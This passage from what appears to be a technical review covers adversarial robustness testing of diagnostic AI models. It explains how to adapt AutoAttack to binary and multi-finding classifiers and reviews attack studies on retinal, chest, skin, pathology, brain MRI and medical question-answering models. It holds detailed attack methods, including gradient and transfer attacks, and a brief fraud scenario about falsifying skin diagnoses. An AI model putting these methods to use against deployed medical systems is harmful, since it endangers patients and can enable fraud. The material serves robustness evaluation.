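Melis and colleagues question whether the full set of attacks is worth the computing time for models that do not mask their gradients. A tester does not know in advance whether a new diagnostic model masks its gradients, and running Square Attack is one way to find out. FAB-T seems easier to drop if computing time is short, but the tester would still have to justify dropping it for the model under test, because it gave the best single result on several of Croce and Hein's 49 models.

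### Models with two or three classes

Many diagnostic models are binary classifiers, which the standard version of AutoAttack does not fit. Its DLR loss uses the third-highest logit, so it needs at least three classes. The targeted form needs at least four, as *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also states. For a chest X-ray model with three classes (COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal), the untargeted DLR loss works but the targeted one does not.

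A model with four to nine classes needs a smaller adjustment. The standard setting targets nine wrong classes, but a seven-class skin model has only six. Torchattacks, another implementation of APGD-T, avoids this by setting the number of targets to the number of classes minus one.

Before it starts, the original AutoAttack software compares the number of model outputs with the selected attacks and targets, and warns if they don't match. It does not replace the unsuitable loss, so the tester has to switch to a custom version and list the attacks to run. For a two-class model, these can be APGD-CE, FAB and Square Attack. APGD then relies on cross-entropy alone and can stall when the model is very confident, although FAB and Square Attack do not use that loss.

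Ma and colleagues attacked three two-class medical models with FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, none of which needs a third class. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* tests tissue-slide models with six attacks, including AutoAttack, which it describes as an ensemble of PGD, FAB and Square Attack. For a task with two or three classes, a reader would also need to know which losses the PGD part used.

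Dong and colleagues report binary and multi-class accuracies separately for their adversarially trained eye and skin models. This is sensible because Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when there were more classes. A two-class model with 60% robust accuracy may be no better defended than a seven-class model with 40%.

### Why one logit needs no special loss

Losing the DLR loss matters less for a binary model than it may seem. Suppose the model computes one logit, z, and reports disease when z is above a threshold. For a patient with the disease, a sensible attack loss must rise whenever z falls. Any such loss is a function h of the logit alone, and the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the pixels:

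∇L = h′(z) · ∇z

Here h′(z), the slope of the loss with respect to the logit, is a single negative number. Its size affects only the length of the gradient, so the sign for each pixel is always the opposite of the sign of ∇z. Every loss that strictly increases with −z and has a non-zero slope therefore gives the same signs. For a healthy patient, the attacker wants to raise z, and the same argument applies with the direction reversed.

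On the three-pixel model from the PGD worked example, the attack therefore takes the same steps with every suitable loss. This also holds for APGD. Its checkpoints depend only on whether the loss rose and which image had the highest loss, so two losses that rank all images in the same order lead to the same decisions.

The exception is rounding. If this model's logit is 0.5 and a developer multiplies it by 1,000, the slope of cross-entropy rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and PGD stops. The simplest remedy is to attack the logit, z, directly, using −z as the loss for diseased patients and z for healthy ones. This loss has a slope of −1 or 1 with respect to the logit, however confident the model is. For a model with two softmax outputs, the difference between the two logits can replace z.

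DLR also helps a multi-class attack focus on a wrong class that can outscore the correct one, but a binary model doesn't need this help because it has only one wrong class. The binary test does lose the extra searching that comes from targeting nine classes. Standard AutoAttack runs 1,000 APGD iterations per image, 100 on cross-entropy and 900 on the targeted loss. Ten random restarts of a 100-iteration attack on the logit would use the same number.

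AutoAttack also has to be adapted to the device's decision threshold. It takes the class with the highest score as the model's answer, so it cannot be run directly on a model with one output. The tester can wrap the model so that it returns two scores, 0 for "no disease" and z − t for "disease", where z is the model's logit and t is the logit at the threshold. For a screening threshold of 0.2, t = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The "disease" score is then z + 1.39, which is the higher score exactly when the device would report disease. Without this adjustment, a test of a two-output model would measure robustness at a threshold of 0.5, which the clinic may never use.

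None of this fixes misleading gradients inside the network. If ∇z is zero or points the wrong way, every loss based on z has the same problem, so Square Attack is still needed.

### Models that report several findings

AutoAttack assumes that each image has exactly one correct class. A chest X-ray model with 15 separate findings breaks this assumption, and AutoAttack can then overstate or understate the model's robustness.

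Suppose a patient has a mass in the lung and fluid around it. The model reports a finding when the logit for that finding is above 0, and it outputs logits of 3 for fluid and 1 for the mass. A tester gives AutoAttack the label "fluid".

| After the attack | Fluid | Mass | What the clinician sees | What AutoAttack counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First altered image | 0.9 | 1.1 | Both findings, as before | A successful attack |
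| Second altered image | 3 | −1 | Fluid only, mass missed | A correct answer |

The order of the two scores determines the result, although it has no clinical meaning. An AutoAttack score from such a test could be too low or too high, and nobody could tell which from the number alone.

A better approach is to treat each finding as a separate yes-or-no question with its own threshold, and attack its logit directly. This shows whether an attacker can hide the mass, whatever happens to the fluid. It can take up to 15 tests per image, and each gives a robust sensitivity for a finding that a doctor would recognise.

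Testing each finding separately does not show whether one altered image can hide several at once. Pal and colleagues attacked all the true findings together by raising the binary cross-entropy between the model's 15 probabilities and the correct labels. They also used a second loss to keep the image realistic. Because the cross-entropy is summed over the findings, an attack meant to hide all of them can keep raising it by pushing an already hidden finding further below its threshold while another stays visible. A tester could avoid this by always trying to lower the probability of whichever true finding is furthest above its threshold.

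| Model output | Problem with standard AutoAttack | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more classes | None from the number of classes | None needed |
| Four to nine classes | Nine targets are too many | Use the number of classes minus one |
| Three classes | Targeted DLR needs a fourth logit | Untargeted DLR, plus an attack on the logit gap for each wrong class |
| Two classes, or one logit | Both forms of DLR need more logits | APGD on the logit or logit gap with restarts, plus FAB and Square Attack |
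| Several findings at once | There is no single correct class | A binary test for each finding, plus a joint attack if hiding several matters |

### Automatic warnings and random outputs

According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, the developers added automatic checks to AutoAttack in September 2021 for cases where the standard version might be unsuitable or insufficient. One check compares Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, with the gradient-based attacks. An attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient-based attacks failed, that suggests the gradients are misleading.

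The warning appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the other attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) based it on the network by Xiao's group, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when Square Attack was repeated with 30 restarts. In a clinical test set of 200 images, each image accounts for 0.5 percentage points, so one image that only Square Attack breaks triggers the warning.

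Other checks detect models whose output changes from run to run. Some models add random noise or crop the image at random before each prediction, so a change that fools the model once may fail the next time. AutoAttack has a separate version for these models. It runs APGD with cross-entropy and with the untargeted DLR loss, and averages 20 gradient calculations at each step. Because DLR needs at least three classes, a randomized binary model would again need an attack on its logit.

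Croce and Hein tested nine models of this kind, using the two APGD attacks on all nine and Square Attack on seven. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, and more than 10 points lower for seven. FAB suited these models poorly because it stops at or near the decision boundary, where a small random change can restore the correct answer. APGD with the cross-entropy loss did best, probably because it keeps pushing the image past the boundary. Robust accuracy also needs a different definition for these models. Croce and Hein averaged it over five predictions, but a hospital might care more about how often a patient's result changes at all.

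### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. By 2021 it held more than 120 evaluations. Its maintainers also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model, and if one of these finds more errors than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from their benchmark because no standard attack tests them reliably: models with random outputs, models with zero gradients, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Parts of a clinical pipeline can also produce zero gradients. If the software rounds a scan to whole grey levels before classifying it, the gradient of that step is zero almost everywhere. Clipping a CT scan to a display window gives a zero gradient for every pixel outside the window. A manufacturer may need to test the pipeline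 with Square Attack or replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation during the attack.

The attack leaderboards cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all sets of ordinary photographs. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier research, on the grounds that changes this small should leave the correct label unchanged. That judgement was made about photographs and can't be assumed to hold for a medical image showing a faint fracture. They also say that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use. A high rank may help a developer choose a training method for a diagnostic model, but the finished model needs its own test on medical images.

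### The same name can mean a different test

Some software uses the name AutoAttack for any collection of attacks. The example in HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack*, a guide for people who test and evaluate image classifiers, runs ten user-chosen PGD configurations, all with ε = 0.1 and at most ten iterations. The example includes neither FAB nor Square Attack, and it reports the result for five images.

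The guide also prints "fully robust: True" when every prediction under attack is wrong. The phrase describes the attack, so a reader who applied it to the model would conclude the opposite of what the test found. A manufacturer who cites AutoAttack should therefore list the attacks that ran, with the loss and the number of targets for each.

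## Why are diagnostic models so easy to flip?

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up, but only if the network gives weight to patterns that tiny changes can alter. The best-supported explanation is that such patterns help to predict the diagnosis, so networks learn to use them in training. This explains why attacks work at all, but not why medical models seem to be fooled by smaller changes than models of ordinary photographs. Researchers have attributed that difference to the texture of medical images, the close resemblance between healthy and diseased images, and the size of the networks.

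### Useful patterns that tiny changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these patterns nonrobust features. A feature, f, is any number that a network can compute from an image. With the label y written as +1 or −1, they define two properties:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

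A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average over images, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change to each image. A nonrobust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose one set of pixels is on average half a grey level brighter than the rest in diseased X-rays, and half a level darker in healthy ones. Averaged over thousands of pixels, this difference could predict the disease well, though nobody would see it. An attacker who may change each pixel by one level can darken that set and brighten the rest, which moves the difference from +0.5 to −1.5. The same attack would only reduce a difference of +20 levels to +18.

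To find out whether real networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a new class at random. They used PGD to alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then relabelled it to match. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the perturbations, because they were almost the only link between images and labels.

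A perturbation can slightly strengthen a visible feature of the new class, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter version of the experiment. They gave each original class the same wrong label every time, so that relying on visible features would lead to wrong answers. A network trained on these images still reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original images and labels.

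### The same experiment on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random version on five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. For each dataset, they trained a network from scratch on images of 32 by 32 pixels. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they chose a random target class and ran 100 steps of PGD towards it at ε = 4/255. They labelled each altered image with its target class, trained a second network on these images, and tested it on the unaltered test images.

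Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. The second network scored well above chance on all five datasets, including 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where it would give 50%. Visible features may have contributed a little to these scores, since they did not run the stricter version.

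They also trained a third network on each set by adversarial training at ε = 4/255, which discourages the use of nonrobust features. They then attacked all the networks with AutoAttack at the same budget. The ordinary networks and those trained only on nonrobust features fell to 0% balanced accuracy, apart from one that still got a single breast image right. The adversarially trained networks kept most of their accuracy:

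| Images | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| Abdominal CT slices | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Two of these tasks, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound, have only two classes, and the standard AutoAttack isn't suited to two-class tasks. Mouton and colleagues don't say how they adapted it, so those two robust scores are less certain than the others.

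### What accuracy costs

If nonrobust features are useful, a network that avoids them should do worse on unaltered images. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mouton and colleagues' networks on these images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue slides, roughly doubling the error rate, and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans.

The result reversed for tissue slides and retinal scans, but not for chest X-rays, when Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images with added noise, blur, altered contrast or JPEG compression. On degraded tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. On degraded retinal scans, the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. A developer might therefore accept some loss of accuracy on clean images if image quality varies between clinics. But the researchers did not train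 the ordinary networks on degraded images, which might have narrowed the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

The loss of clean accuracy may be avoidable. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant difference between ordinary and adversarially trained models on large sets of X-rays. Its models used dual batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values separately for real and attacked images. The study measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which shows how well a model ranks diseased above healthy patients, whereas Mouton and colleagues measured balanced accuracy. Images of 32 by 32 pixels also lose much of the visible detail that a robust network would need. A full-size diagnostic model could lose well under 12 points.

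### Errors that belong to one network

Some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network, then ran the altered images through four more networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights. They counted an example as a bug if the outputs of those four networks hardly changed. If the four networks' predictions also changed, the attack had probably altered a pattern that all of them had learned.

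Bugs made up a smaller share of successful attacks as the budget grew, falling from 51% at ε = 1/255 to 32% at 3/255, 10% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. These figures depend on the cut-off for "hardly moved", and other cut-offs gave between 23% and 64% at 1/255. When Crawford and colleagues trained networks on images altered to exploit bugs, accuracy on ordinary photographs was about 8% to 11%, no better than guessing.

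Mouton and colleagues used a budget of 4/255, at which most successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network altered predictive patterns. Many medical attack studies use smaller budgets, where bugs may be more common, though Crawford and colleagues did not test medical models. A manufacturer that retrained a model on the same data would probably change its bugs, and therefore which images an attack can flip at a small budget, but the new model would learn much the same nonrobust features.

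Adversarial training also protected the CIFAR-10 networks from bugs at small budgets. So the high AutoAttack scores of Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained networks do not by themselves show that nonrobust features caused the ordinary networks' failures. The relabelling experiment is better evidence, because a network cannot learn to diagnose from another network's bugs.

### Do medical images need smaller changes?

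Ma and colleagues argued that medical models are easier to attack than models of natural images. They took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on photographs, and retrained it to detect diabetic eye disease, pneumothorax and melanoma. They then ran white-box, untargeted attacks at budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, accuracy was:

| Attack | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
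|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |

On chest X-rays, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.56% even at 0.3/255, which is at most 0.3 grey levels.

These figures show that the models were extremely fragile. The comparison with natural images is weaker, because Ma and colleagues did not run the same attacks on a photograph model. They cited an earlier paper for the claim that attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255, but that figure is for targeted attacks, which are harder than the untargeted ones they ran. Even under a targeted attack, Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell to 3.7% accuracy at 3/255. CIFAR-10 images also have 49 times fewer pixels than the medical images, so an attacker has fewer small changes to combine.

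In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared medical and natural images more fairly by training the same six networks on seven sets of radiology images and four sets of natural images, all as two-class tasks at 224 by 224 pixels. The models trained on medical images were substantially more vulnerable. Training-set sizes were the same for both kinds of image, so this result cannot be explained by the small size of medical datasets, which Dong and colleagues suggest adds to the risk.

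They link the difference to what they call label sharpness:

K = max over pairs of |y_j − y_k| / ‖x_j − x_k‖

With labels of 0 and 1, the label sharpness K is one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. K was about 0.00025 for medical datasets and 0.0001 for natural ones, so the closest medical pair was about two and a half times nearer together than the closest natural pair. That makes sense, since a small tumour can change the diagnosis while leaving most of the scan the same, whereas a cat and a lorry differ almost everywhere. Across the datasets, robustness fell as label sharpness rose.

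This is a correlation across eleven datasets, and one mislabelled image could raise K, the measure of label sharpness, because K depends on a single pair of images. Images with different labels can also be very similar without making a model fragile. If a radiologist can see the tumour but not the perturbation, a decision boundary can exist that no allowed perturbation would push the image across. Label sharpness may explain why such a boundary is harder to learn from medical images.

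### Texture outside the lesion

Ma and colleagues offered a different explanation. They argued that the rich biological textures in medical images draw the network's attention away from the lesion. Their evidence was a set of saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a change would most affect the loss. In some of the medical images, these pixels covered a much larger area than in the photographs. They showed only a few examples and called the argument partial because natural images can have complex textures too.

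*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* gives this some support. In successful attacks on CT images of a test object, most whole-image statistics stayed stable while certain texture measures changed consistently. But a fine pattern added to an image will usually alter its texture, whether or not the network relies on texture.

The texture explanation overlaps with the one based on nonrobust features. Background texture that helps to predict the disease is a nonrobust feature whenever a small change can reverse it. If the texture is only a distraction, a network should be able to ignore it without losing accuracy. Mouton and colleagues' networks lost accuracy through adversarial training, which suggests that at least some of these patterns are useful, although their experiment did not separate background from lesion.

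Ma and colleagues also found that simple detectors trained on the network's internal values could recognise attacked medical images, with an AUC above 98% against all four attacks. Evidently the altered images produced different internal values from ordinary images of the wrong class, so the attacks did more than swap one class's usual features for another's. None of the attacks were designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier, so the result is no evidence that a detector would stop an attacker who knew about it.

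### Are the networks too large?

Ma and colleagues attribute the vulnerability mainly to networks that are too large for simple medical tasks. They plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose far more steeply for medical images than for photographs. However, they never varied the size of the network, and a steep loss can also come from the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect the decisions.

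*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers and a plain five-layer network called CBR-LargeT on chest X-rays, skin images and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Each attack ran PGD for 20 steps towards the least likely class.

Their budgets run from 0.01 to 10, although they scaled the images from 0 to 1. Taken literally, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the image completely. They write the budgets for adversarial training as 3/255, 1/255 and 10/255, so ε = 10 in the tests almost certainly means 10/255, or 10 grey levels. On that reading, accuracy under PGD was:

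| Training | Images | ε in grey levels | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chest X-ray | 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Skin | 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary | OCT | 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |
| Adversarial | Chest X-ray | 10 | – | 82.1% | 74.1% | 73.0% | 61.1% |
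| Adversarial | Skin | 1 | – | 82.4% | 74.5% | 80.0% | 74.9% |
| Adversarial | OCT | 4 | – | 47.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 68.0% |

With ordinary training, the shallowest networks scored highest under attack on all three kinds of image, although every network scored between 95% and 98% before the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budgets in these rows to show the widest gap. Beyond 20 layers, extra depth made little difference on skin and OCT images, where scores varied by 8 to 16 points between training runs.

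After adversarial training, the smallest ResNet is still the most robust on chest X-rays, but a larger one is more robust on OCT. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the best clean accuracy tends to be the most robust. That fits ResNet-50 on OCT, whose clean accuracy was 88.7%, but not ResNet-8, which had the second-best clean accuracy, 78.1%, and the worst accuracy under attack. The chest X-ray test also used more than three times the perturbation budget used in training, while the OCT test used less than half of it.

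CBR-LargeT has the fewest layers, but not necessarily the fewest weights. Its filters measure 7 by 7, and their number starts at 32 and doubles at each layer, which gives about 8.5 million weights. A ResNet-8 in its common narrow form has fewer than 100,000. Rodriguez and colleagues do not give the widths of their ResNets, so their results may reflect depth or design more than the number of weights. On the chest X-rays and skin images, PGD did hardly more damage to CBR-LargeT than FGSM did. That could mean the network is nearly linear over such small changes, or that its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. A gradient-free attack could help distinguish these explanations, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not run one.

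Tests on ordinary images mostly contradict the claim that large networks are more fragile. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested increasingly wide networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. They found that larger networks were more robust, and checked the result with AutoAttack and software that detects failed attacks. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also found that larger models tended to be more robust within one family of designs, but that size and robustness had little correlation across families.

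Medical tasks could still behave differently. To find out, someone would have to widen one model design step by step, using the same medical images each time, and attack every version with AutoAttack. Until then, Rodriguez and colleagues' advice to choose the smallest model that performs adequately is a reasonable starting point, but a manufacturer would need to attack that model before calling it robust.

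## What have attack tests of diagnostic models found?

In white-box tests, PGD has made ordinary diagnostic models misclassify nearly every image. Transfer attacks, which do not use the target's internals, have ranged from leaving accuracy almost unchanged to reducing it almost to zero. Adversarial training has modestly reduced accuracy on unaltered images and greatly improved scores under attack, though mostly in tests that used the same kind of attack as the training.

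### Eye, chest and skin images

The first broad medical test dates from 2018. Finlayson and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ordinary photographs, to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up skin photographs. They ran 20 steps of white-box PGD at ε = 0.02, which is about 5 or 2.5 grey levels, depending on their pixel scale. Accuracy fell from 91.0% on retinal images, 94.9% on X-rays and 87.6% on skin images to 0% on all three.

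The AUC also fell to 0 on all three tasks. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and 0 means that the model ranks every diseased image below every healthy one. The attack achieved this by making healthy images look diseased to the model and diseased images look healthy. A dishonest dermatologist billing for unnecessary surgery would only need to make benign moles look malignant. This fraud would work just as well, even though the model would still recognise real melanomas and its overall accuracy would fall less.

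Ma and colleagues later attacked ResNet-50 models on the same three tasks with about a fifth of the nominal budget, and accuracy again fell to almost zero. When an attack succeeds on every image, comparing the models' fragility requires a smaller budget.

### Tissue slides: convolutional networks and transformers

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022) compares two network designs. A convolutional network such as ResNet processes an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and can relate each patch to any other. The researchers trained both to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, and tested them on slides from 249 other patients. They repeated the comparison with two types of stomach cancer.

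The two designs did equally well on unaltered slides, but not under PGD. These are the AUCs:

| Network and cancer | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, kidney | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ViT, kidney | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, stomach | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

The ViT was also significantly more robust on stomach cancer.

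These budgets are extremely small. If the researchers scaled pixels from 0 to 1, the largest is 0.38 of a grey level, and saving an attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round every change away. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the software had loaded the slide. The results are better evidence of how sensitive the networks are than of what someone could do to a hospital's image files.

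Misleading gradients probably do not explain the ViT's advantage. On 450 image tiles from the kidney slides at ε = 0.0015, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 24.0% of tiles against the ResNet and 3.1% against the ViT. AutoAttack succeeded on 48.7% of tiles against the ResNet, 13.3% against the ViT and 56.9% against BiT, a convolutional network with more weights than the ResNet and more training on ordinary photographs. Extra training data alone therefore does not seem to make a network robust.

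The researchers concluded that large-scale use of AI in pathology should rely on ViTs. But at a larger budget of ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 grey levels, PGD succeeded on 64.0% of tiles against the ResNet and 60.9% against the ViT. The researchers discount this budget because people can begin to see the changes. However, they report no success rates between 0.38 and 25 grey levels, the range in which most other medical attack studies set their budgets.

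The attacks may also not have worked properly at ε = 0.1. The budget was 67 times larger than at 0.0015, yet PGD's success rate against the ResNet rose only from 50.2% to 64.0%. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and should do better than a single FGSM step, but it succeeded less often (54.9% compared with 64.2%). This may be partly because the standard AutoAttack does not fit a task with only three classes. A better-tuned attack would probably have made both networks misclassify more tiles.

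### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in words. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on OmniMedVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about medical images. They used about 89,000 image-question pairs, covering eight kinds of image from CT to microscopy, and kept a fifth for testing. They worked mostly on Qwen3-VL-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion weights, training one version to answer directly and another to write out its reasoning first.

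| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, answers directly | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, reasons first | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, answers directly | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, reasons first | 91.47% | 84.45% |

The improvement from about 25% to 84% is large, but it is hard to judge how strong the attack was because Pramana and colleagues do not give the test's budget or its number of steps or restarts. For the attack used in training, they give a budget of 0.01 and five steps of 0.002. Starting from the original value, five such steps only just reach the limit, so none are left to correct an early move in the wrong direction. The training attack also changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts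 its input, so its budget cannot be converted to grey levels.

The undefended models' scores also suggest that the attack was weak. If each question has four options, guessing gives 25%. PGD is meant to steer a model away from the correct answer, so a successful white-box attack should push accuracy well below 25%, as it did for Finlayson and colleagues. A score of about 25% would be expected if the attack made the image unreadable to the model without controlling its answer. A stronger attack might lower the adversarially trained models' scores much further.

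Medical fine-tuning appears to have made the model far more fragile, since the original version lost only 18.5 points under attack. This could be a real effect, because a model that relies little on the image is less affected when someone alters it. But the original version's scores are whole percentages for every kind of image, with and without the attack, which suggests that Pramana and colleagues tested it on only about 100 questions of each kind. The two versions may therefore have been tested on different questions.

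Pramana and colleagues also suggest that explicit reasoning helps a model to resist attack, because the version that reasons before answering scored 2.2 points higher after adversarial training. Another explanation is that this version is harder to attack with gradients. It writes many words before its answer, and each word is a discrete choice that gradients can't pass through. They acknowledge that they did not try attacks aimed at the reasoning, or the Carlini–Wagner attack.

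### Questionnaires and patient records

Small changes are harder to define for patient records than for images, where they are changes nobody can see. A clinician can read every value in a record, and a yes-or-no answer cannot change slightly. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a model that predicts from up to 50 survey answers whether a person will die within four years. To keep the altered answers medically possible, Liu imposed 247 rules, for example that a pregnant respondent must be a woman aged 15 to 50. With answers scaled from −1 to 1, AutoAttack changed 36.5% of correct predictions at the smallest budget (0.1), which lets each answer move by 5% of its range, and 91.1% at the largest (2.0), which lets each answer take any value. Liu's example of a large change is a 20-year-old who becomes 60. The altered record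 may obey every rule, but it describes someone with a different risk of dying, so a changed prediction may be correct. Tests on patient records therefore also need to check that the correct prediction has stayed the same. The exact success rates deserve little weight, because Liu's version of AutoAttack includes the DLR loss, which needs at least three classes, and the model has only two.

### Attacks computed on another model

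Finlayson and colleagues also computed PGD perturbations on a second model for each task and applied them to the first. They called this a black-box attack, but it was strictly a grey-box attack, because the second model had the same architecture as the target and the attacker therefore knew something about the target.

| Images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, transferred PGD | AUC, no attack | AUC, transferred PGD |
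|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0.01% | 0.910 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 15.1% | 0.937 | 0.014 |
| Skin photographs | 87.6% | 37.9% | 0.858 | 0.071 |

The skin model's 37.9% accuracy under attack overstates how much of its ability it kept. Its AUC was 0.07, which means it scored a randomly chosen malignant image above a randomly chosen benign one only 7% of the time. A hospital could not fix this by moving the decision threshold.

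Attackers may not need to know the exact architecture either. Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical image models start from one of a few networks already trained on ImageNet photographs. They suggest that this lack of variety could make transfer attacks easier.

A test on brain scans fits that suggestion. In *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained seven networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI. One, BrainNet, is a modified ResNet-101. Three more are versions of BrainNet that use dilation in their last blocks, which means the filters sample pixels that are further apart. The other three, called BrainNeXt, use ResNeXt, a related design that processes the image along many parallel paths. The researchers computed attacks on each network and tried them on the others.

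At ε = 0.03, or about 7.7 grey levels, PGD images computed on a dilated network lowered BrainNet's accuracy to 58.36%. Images from one dilated network lowered the accuracy of another to 60.35%. Accuracy stayed above 88% for both targets when the images came from a BrainNeXt network. Their accuracy before the attack was probably in the mid to high 90% range, judging by the drops Deem and colleagues report for FGSM.

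BrainNet and the dilated networks share most of their design, and possibly many of their weights. Deem and colleagues kept BrainNet's early layers at their ImageNet values during training. Anyone can download such weights, so an attacker could know a large part of the model without access to the hospital's copy. If the dilated networks kept the same layers, the attacks between them were closer to white-box attacks than the term "black-box" suggests.

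Deem and colleagues attribute BrainNeXt's resistance to its parallel paths. However, they mention ImageNet training only for BrainNet, so different starting weights could also explain it. Training both designs from the same kind of starting weights and testing them again would help separate the two explanations. BrainNeXt's accuracy also fell by about 22% on full-size images under white-box FGSM, which is a weak test of robustness because it takes only one gradient step.

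The lowest scores came from networks trained without random flips and rotations on images reduced from 512 to 160 pixels a side. These networks were still accurate on unaltered scans, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed their vulnerability to attack. The attack's settings also affected the scores. At the same budget, BrainNet's lowest accuracy fell from 64.31% with 10 steps of 0.003 to 58.36% with 20 steps of 0.0075.

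We can learn much less from the largest study of transfer attacks on medical images than its size suggests. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, model, attack and budget. They report that attacks computed on one transformer succeeded against another 91% to 93% of the time, compared with about 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. This would be a serious concern for hospitals that chose transformers for their robustness.

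But the networks in this study had been trained only on ImageNet, not on medical images. Curl and colleagues define attack success as the share of images that a network misclassifies after the attack, but do not report accuracy before the attack. A network that was never trained for a task gets most images wrong even without an attack. Random guessing among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time.

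Errors of this kind would also explain Curl and colleagues' main finding, that attack success hardly depends on the size of the perturbation. When attacks were transferred between convolutional networks, the success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the perturbation budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. Most of the errors were probably there before the attack, though Curl and colleagues conclude instead that success rate and perturbation size measure different things.

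The study's best transfer result, a 92.3% success rate, came from combining the gradients of all the networks in a family. If those networks included the target, the attack used the target's own gradients and was not a transfer attack. The study does not establish whether attacks transfer more easily between transformers trained to diagnose.

### One perturbation for every image

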